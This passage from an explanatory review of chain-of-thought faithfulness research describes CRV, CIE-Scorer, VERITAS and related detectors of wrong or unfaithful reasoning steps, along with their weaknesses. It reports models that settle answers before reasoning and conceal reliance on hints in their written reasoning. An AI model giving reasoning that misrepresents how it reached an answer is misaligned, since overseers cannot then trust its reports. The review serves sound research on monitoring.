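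Jia and colleagues keep the reward the same but change how the model learns from it. One of their methods blocks the training signal that would strengthen direct connections from the prompt to the answer, which encourages the model to pass information through its reasoning. They report that on arithmetic with hints and on code repair, this kind of training made shortcuts more visible in the model's reasoning. The training doesn't require a list of forbidden cues, although they measured part of the improvement with hints.

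Nguyen and colleagues add a vector associated with acknowledging hints to the model's internal states while it writes. They compute the vector by comparing the model's states in responses that mention a hint with those in responses that don't. For Gemma 3 12B on one set of questions, acknowledgement rose from 62% to 89%. Among the answers that matched the hint, the share that didn't acknowledge it fell from 31% to 5%, while the number of matching answers hardly changed. The effect was much smaller on two other sets of questions, and the method did not work reliably on the two smaller models. Circuit-based verification also uses internal states, but to find errors in the reasoning.

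## Detecting reasoning errors from internal computation

A reasoning step can be wrong and still be a faithful record of the model's computation. For example, a model summarising the ferry article might write "48 passengers and 12 crew make 50" because it added the two numbers but lost the carried 1. A correct step can also be unfaithful. If the model had already taken 60 from the licence sentence and wrote "48 passengers and 12 crew make 60" to justify that number, the sum would be correct but would have played no part in producing the answer.

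The second case may be common. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) presents evidence that instruction-tuned models often determine their answer before they write any reasoning.

Answer correctness is also a poor predictor of the expert faithfulness labels that Shen and colleagues collected for FaithCoT-Bench. Labeling reasoning chains faithful when their answers are correct and unfaithful when they are wrong would match the expert labels 68% of the time, compared with 67% for labeling every chain faithful.

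*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026; first version October 2025) presents Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), a method that uses a model's internal computation to detect incorrect reasoning steps. Zhao, the Edinburgh doctoral student who had earlier developed HERMAN, did this work as an intern at Meta, where all the co-authors were based.

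### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token's hidden state separately. The individual units of the feed-forward part are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated concepts. CRV replaces this part with a transcoder, a substitute that learns to produce the same output from a small number of active features:

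$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) \approx W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x).$$

Here $x$ is the token's hidden state and $\mathrm{MLP}(x)$ is the output of the original feed-forward part. $W_{\text{enc}}$ gives each feature a score, TopK keeps the highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and $W_{\text{dec}}$ turns the remaining features into an output. Zhao and colleagues trained a transcoder for each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, with 131,072 features per layer. At most 128 of them, about one in a thousand, can be active for any token. Ideally each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as multiplication.

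An attribution graph shows how these features contribute to the model's next token. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the most likely next tokens. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to the target. To take invented numbers, if a feature for "14" has an activation of 2 and a connection of 0.5 to a multiplication feature, it contributes 1.0. If another feature contributes 0.7 and there are no others, the multiplication feature receives 1.7. DiffMask finds what a model can do without, whereas these graphs divide up what each feature receives.

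The contributions add up in this way only if the attention patterns stay fixed. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic developed this kind of graph further. They point out that the graph therefore shows what information moved from one token to another, but not why it moved.

### How CRV classifies a step

CRV computes one graph for each reasoning step, at the step's last token, and removes the nodes and edges with little influence. It then reduces the graph to a list of numbers, including how many features are active in each layer, how strong their activations are, how densely they are connected, and how certain the model is of its next token. A standard classifier learns from these numbers to tell wrong steps from correct ones. The numbers don't depend on what any feature means, so the classifier cannot use, for example, whether an addition feature was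 active during an addition.

A graph at the last token of "7 * 14 = 98" traces how the model predicts what comes after the 98, not how it produced the 98. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the hidden state has accumulated signs of any faulty computation by then.

The researchers tested CRV on Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions with single-digit numbers, and GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the solutions, and a larger Llama model labeled each step as correct or incorrect. For the Boolean and arithmetic tasks, the researchers also had the model write out the simplified expression after every step, and a program checked whether its value was still right. They kept a label only if the larger model and the program agreed, and they dropped everything after the first error in a solution, because a later step can be a correct calculation with a wrong number.

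This filtering probably removed many errors. The model gave wrong answers to about 23% of the arithmetic expressions, which would be over 9,000 of the 40,000 that the researchers generated, but the final data contain only about 1,900 wrong arithmetic steps. CRV's results on arithmetic therefore apply to the clearest errors, which may be easier to detect than the rest.

### How well it finds errors

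The table gives each method's AUROC (another name for AUC) for detecting wrong steps. The last column shows the share of correct steps that CRV flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of wrong steps.

| Task | Wrong steps in the data | Best baseline, AUROC | CRV, AUROC | Correct steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.2% | 58.81 | 75.87 | 79.17% |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 76.45 | 92.47 | 37.09% |
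| GSM8K | 6.6% | 62.55 | 70.17 | 79.61% |

CRV did best on all three tasks, but it was trained on labelled steps from the same task, while the baselines in the table are simple, untrained scores based on the model's output probabilities or raw output values. The only trained baselines, classifiers applied to the average hidden state, scored between 53 and 56.

Because errors are rare, even an AUROC of 92 leads to many false alarms. Among 10,000 arithmetic steps, about 120 would be wrong. To catch 114 of them, CRV would also flag about 3,660 correct steps, so only 3% of its warnings would be correct. On GSM8K the figure would be about 8%, hardly better than the 6.6% for random warnings. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more errors. The Boolean results are also uncertain, since the dataset has only about 250 wrong steps, about 50 of them in the test set.

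Zhao and colleagues describe the graphs as execution traces, in which a faulty computation leaves a recognisable pattern. They also computed each graph at the last token of the previous step, before the model had written any of the step being checked. This lowered the AUROC from 92.47 to 85.95 on arithmetic and from 75.87 to 68.66 on Boolean expressions, but made almost no difference on GSM8K (70.32 before the step and 70.17 after). The GSM8K result raises doubts about their description for that dataset, because a graph computed before the step can't contain a trace of the finished error. It may show that the model is about to make a mistake, or only that the next step is hard.

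Difficulty is unlikely to explain all of CRV's advantage on arithmetic, because the advantage remained when the researchers compared only expressions with the same number of operators. Leaving out the measures of the graph's shape (its density, connections and paths) lowered the AUROC by only 1.6 points, while leaving out those of the features' strength and influence lowered it by 4.2.

### Transfer between tasks

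A classifier trained to detect wrong reasoning steps on one task mostly doesn't work on another, which suggests that wrong steps have no common internal pattern. The table gives AUROC, where 50 is equivalent to guessing.

| Trained on | Tested on Boolean | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.87 | 69.59 | 44.37 |
| Arithmetic | 61.58 | 92.47 | 57.04 |
| GSM8K | 45.77 | 55.11 | 70.17 |
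| All three | 65.18 | 90.51 | 70.62 |

Classifiers trained on one task and tested on another beat the best untrained baseline in only one of six cases, when trained on arithmetic and tested on Boolean expressions, and did worse than guessing in two. Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors have different patterns in different tasks. One classifier can learn several patterns, since training on all three tasks together worked nearly as well as training on each separately for arithmetic and GSM8K, though not for Boolean expressions. But a user would need labelled errors from every kind of task the model performs.

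### Correcting steps by changing a feature

The researchers also used the graphs to repair two faulty solutions. One expression was (7\*((5+9)+7)). The model added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied 7 by 14 instead of first adding 7, and ended with 105. CRV flagged the multiplication step. In that step's graph, a multiplication feature in the last layer was unusually active. When the researchers set this feature to zero and reran the step, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and then 7 \* 21 = 147, which is correct.

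The second expression was (-(5+(4\*9))). The model computed 41 for the inner sum but then subtracted it from −1, giving −42. Strengthening a multiplication feature made the model multiply 41 by −1 instead.

These experiments are better evidence than the classifier's scores, which are only correlations, because they show that the features affected what the model wrote. They are weaker evidence that the researchers had found the cause of either mistake. A last-layer multiplication feature acts just before the output, so suppressing it might prevent a multiplication whatever had led the model to choose one. The researchers also knew the right next step. Two successes don't show how often such a change would work, or how often it would spoil a correct step. Zhao and colleagues present the repairs as a proof of concept, not a general solution.

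The first example also shows how faithfulness differs from correctness. The intervention suggests that the model was in fact multiplying when it wrote "7 \* 14 = 98". If so, the step was faithful but still wrong, and CRV correctly flagged it.

### The replacement model and the cost

The graphs describe a replacement model, which has transcoders in place of the original's feed-forward parts and may not work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues measured how often the two models predict the same next token, using an 18-layer original and prompts on which it was right but not very confident. The predictions matched half the time with their largest set of transcoders, each of which could write to several layers. They matched less often with transcoders confined to one layer, the kind used in CRV.

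To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add back whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce, as separate error nodes. The resulting model's outputs match the original's exactly, but the researchers warn that the two models may still use different mechanisms. They check this by changing features and comparing the effects with those the graph predicts. The results generally agree, with some deviations.

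Zhao and colleagues tested CRV's predictions against labelled steps, so none of this undermines its scores, but it does make them harder to interpret. The classifier receives the influence of the error nodes as one of its inputs, so it may partly be detecting text that the transcoders represent badly.

The computing power required is a more immediate obstacle. Training the transcoders took 32 high-end GPUs, and every reasoning step needs its own graph. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses attribution graphs to predict whether generated code is correct, used a 2-billion-parameter model and excluded prompts longer than 550 characters. Zhao and colleagues describe CRV as a scientific instrument, not a practical checker. They also tested only one 8-billion-parameter model and avoided reasoning models, whose searching and backtracking would make single steps harder to study.

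### Predicting faithfulness from internal states

A classifier like CRV's could learn to detect unfaithful reasoning instead, if it had the right labels. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* by retraining CRV on the labels in FaithCoT-Bench. The retrained CRV was 68% accurate on questions about common misconceptions and 63% accurate on algebra, but it ran out of memory on logic and biomedical questions.

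Their own method, CIE-Scorer, traces only the most informative tokens in each sentence, which cuts peak memory use by about half. It then compares a graph of the traced computation with a graph of the written sentences and treats a large difference as a sign of unfaithfulness. It reached 78% and 77% on the two datasets that CRV could handle. Training adjusts the difference between the graphs to be small for chains labelled faithful and large for the others, so it is not an independent measure of faithfulness.

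VERITAS, a detector from King's College London and Nanyang Technological University, does without attribution graphs. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, base it on the Jacobian lens, which translates a hidden state $h$ in layer $\ell$ into the words it would make the model more likely to write:

$$\text{lens}_\ell(h) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\, h)\big).$$

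The matrix $J_\ell$ estimates how a change in layer $\ell$ affects the final layer, averaged over a large amount of text, and $W_U$ is the model's usual conversion from final states to words. VERITAS uses the lens in four steps:

1. It pairs faithful and unfaithful chains for the same question and averages the difference between their hidden states, separately for each layer and each fifth of the chain.
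2. It finds the words whose directions best match these differences. In one dataset they included "text", "provided" and "assess".
3. For a new chain, it measures how strongly the hidden states match these words, and how the match changes across layers and over the course of the reasoning.
4. A logistic regression predicts the label from these measurements.

Averaged over five datasets, VERITAS had a balanced accuracy of 74.9% with Qwen3 4B and 73.7% with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 65.5% and 64.4% for the best baselines. The comparison somewhat favours VERITAS, since Wang and colleagues report whichever combination of features scored best. Performance varied widely by dataset, from 85% and 88% on BonaFide, a dataset of misleading hints, to 64% and 62% on biomedical questions.

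When Wang and colleagues applied the detector unchanged to another part of FaithCoT-Bench, its balanced accuracy fell from about 72% to 64%. Keeping 88% to 90% of the original score is less impressive than it sounds, because guessing would keep about 69%.

The most serious problem with VERITAS is that, for most of the reasoning chains, it uses the internal states of a model that didn't write them. These chains came from other models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Wang and colleagues fed the finished text to Qwen3 or Llama and recorded that model's states, which can't reveal how GPT-4o mini reached its answer, except through clues in the text. For these chains, VERITAS is in effect a sophisticated text classifier. CRV and CIE-Scorer instead use the states of the model that wrote the reasoning.

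### Where the labels come from

Two experts labelled FaithCoT-Bench from the text alone. They worked separately, then discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they could not settle. One question asked what "coma" originally stood for. The model traced the word to the Greek for deep sleep, concluded that it had never stood for anything, and chose the correct answer. The experts labelled this reasoning unfaithful because it overturned an earlier conclusion without explanation. The model may still have reached its answer by this reasoning, even if the reasoning has that flaw.

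Shen and colleagues offer such visible signs as a practical substitute for the model's hidden reasoning, and they plan to check them against its internal computation. A detector trained on the experts' labels can't provide that check, because a high score would only show that the hidden states predict the experts' judgments, which may not match what happened in the model.

BonaFide's labels have a firmer basis. Each prompt contains a hint towards a wrong answer, and the dataset keeps only chains that end in that answer. A chain counts as faithful if it acknowledges relying on the hint. Researchers use the same kind of test on written explanations, and it covers only the hint's influence, not the rest of the reasoning. Of the 1,016 chains, 87.5% are unfaithful by this standard.

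Hints are more informative when the internal states being studied come from the model that received the hints. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained simple classifiers on such states to detect reasoning that justifies a hinted answer without mentioning the hint. The classifiers could predict this before the model had written any reasoning, when there was no text to take clues from.

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) presents a different approach that needs no labels. It removes one sentence at a time from the prompt or the reasoning and measures how the probability of each later sentence changes. For the ferry article's three sentences and four steps of reasoning, this would take seven extra runs and would not require transcoders or access to hidden states. If "48 passengers and 12 crew make 60" became much less probable without the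 licence sentence, the written sum would not be the whole explanation. As with erasure, removing one sentence may change little when another would be enough to produce the 60. The test also cannot detect influences from outside the text, such as another report of the accident in the model's training data.
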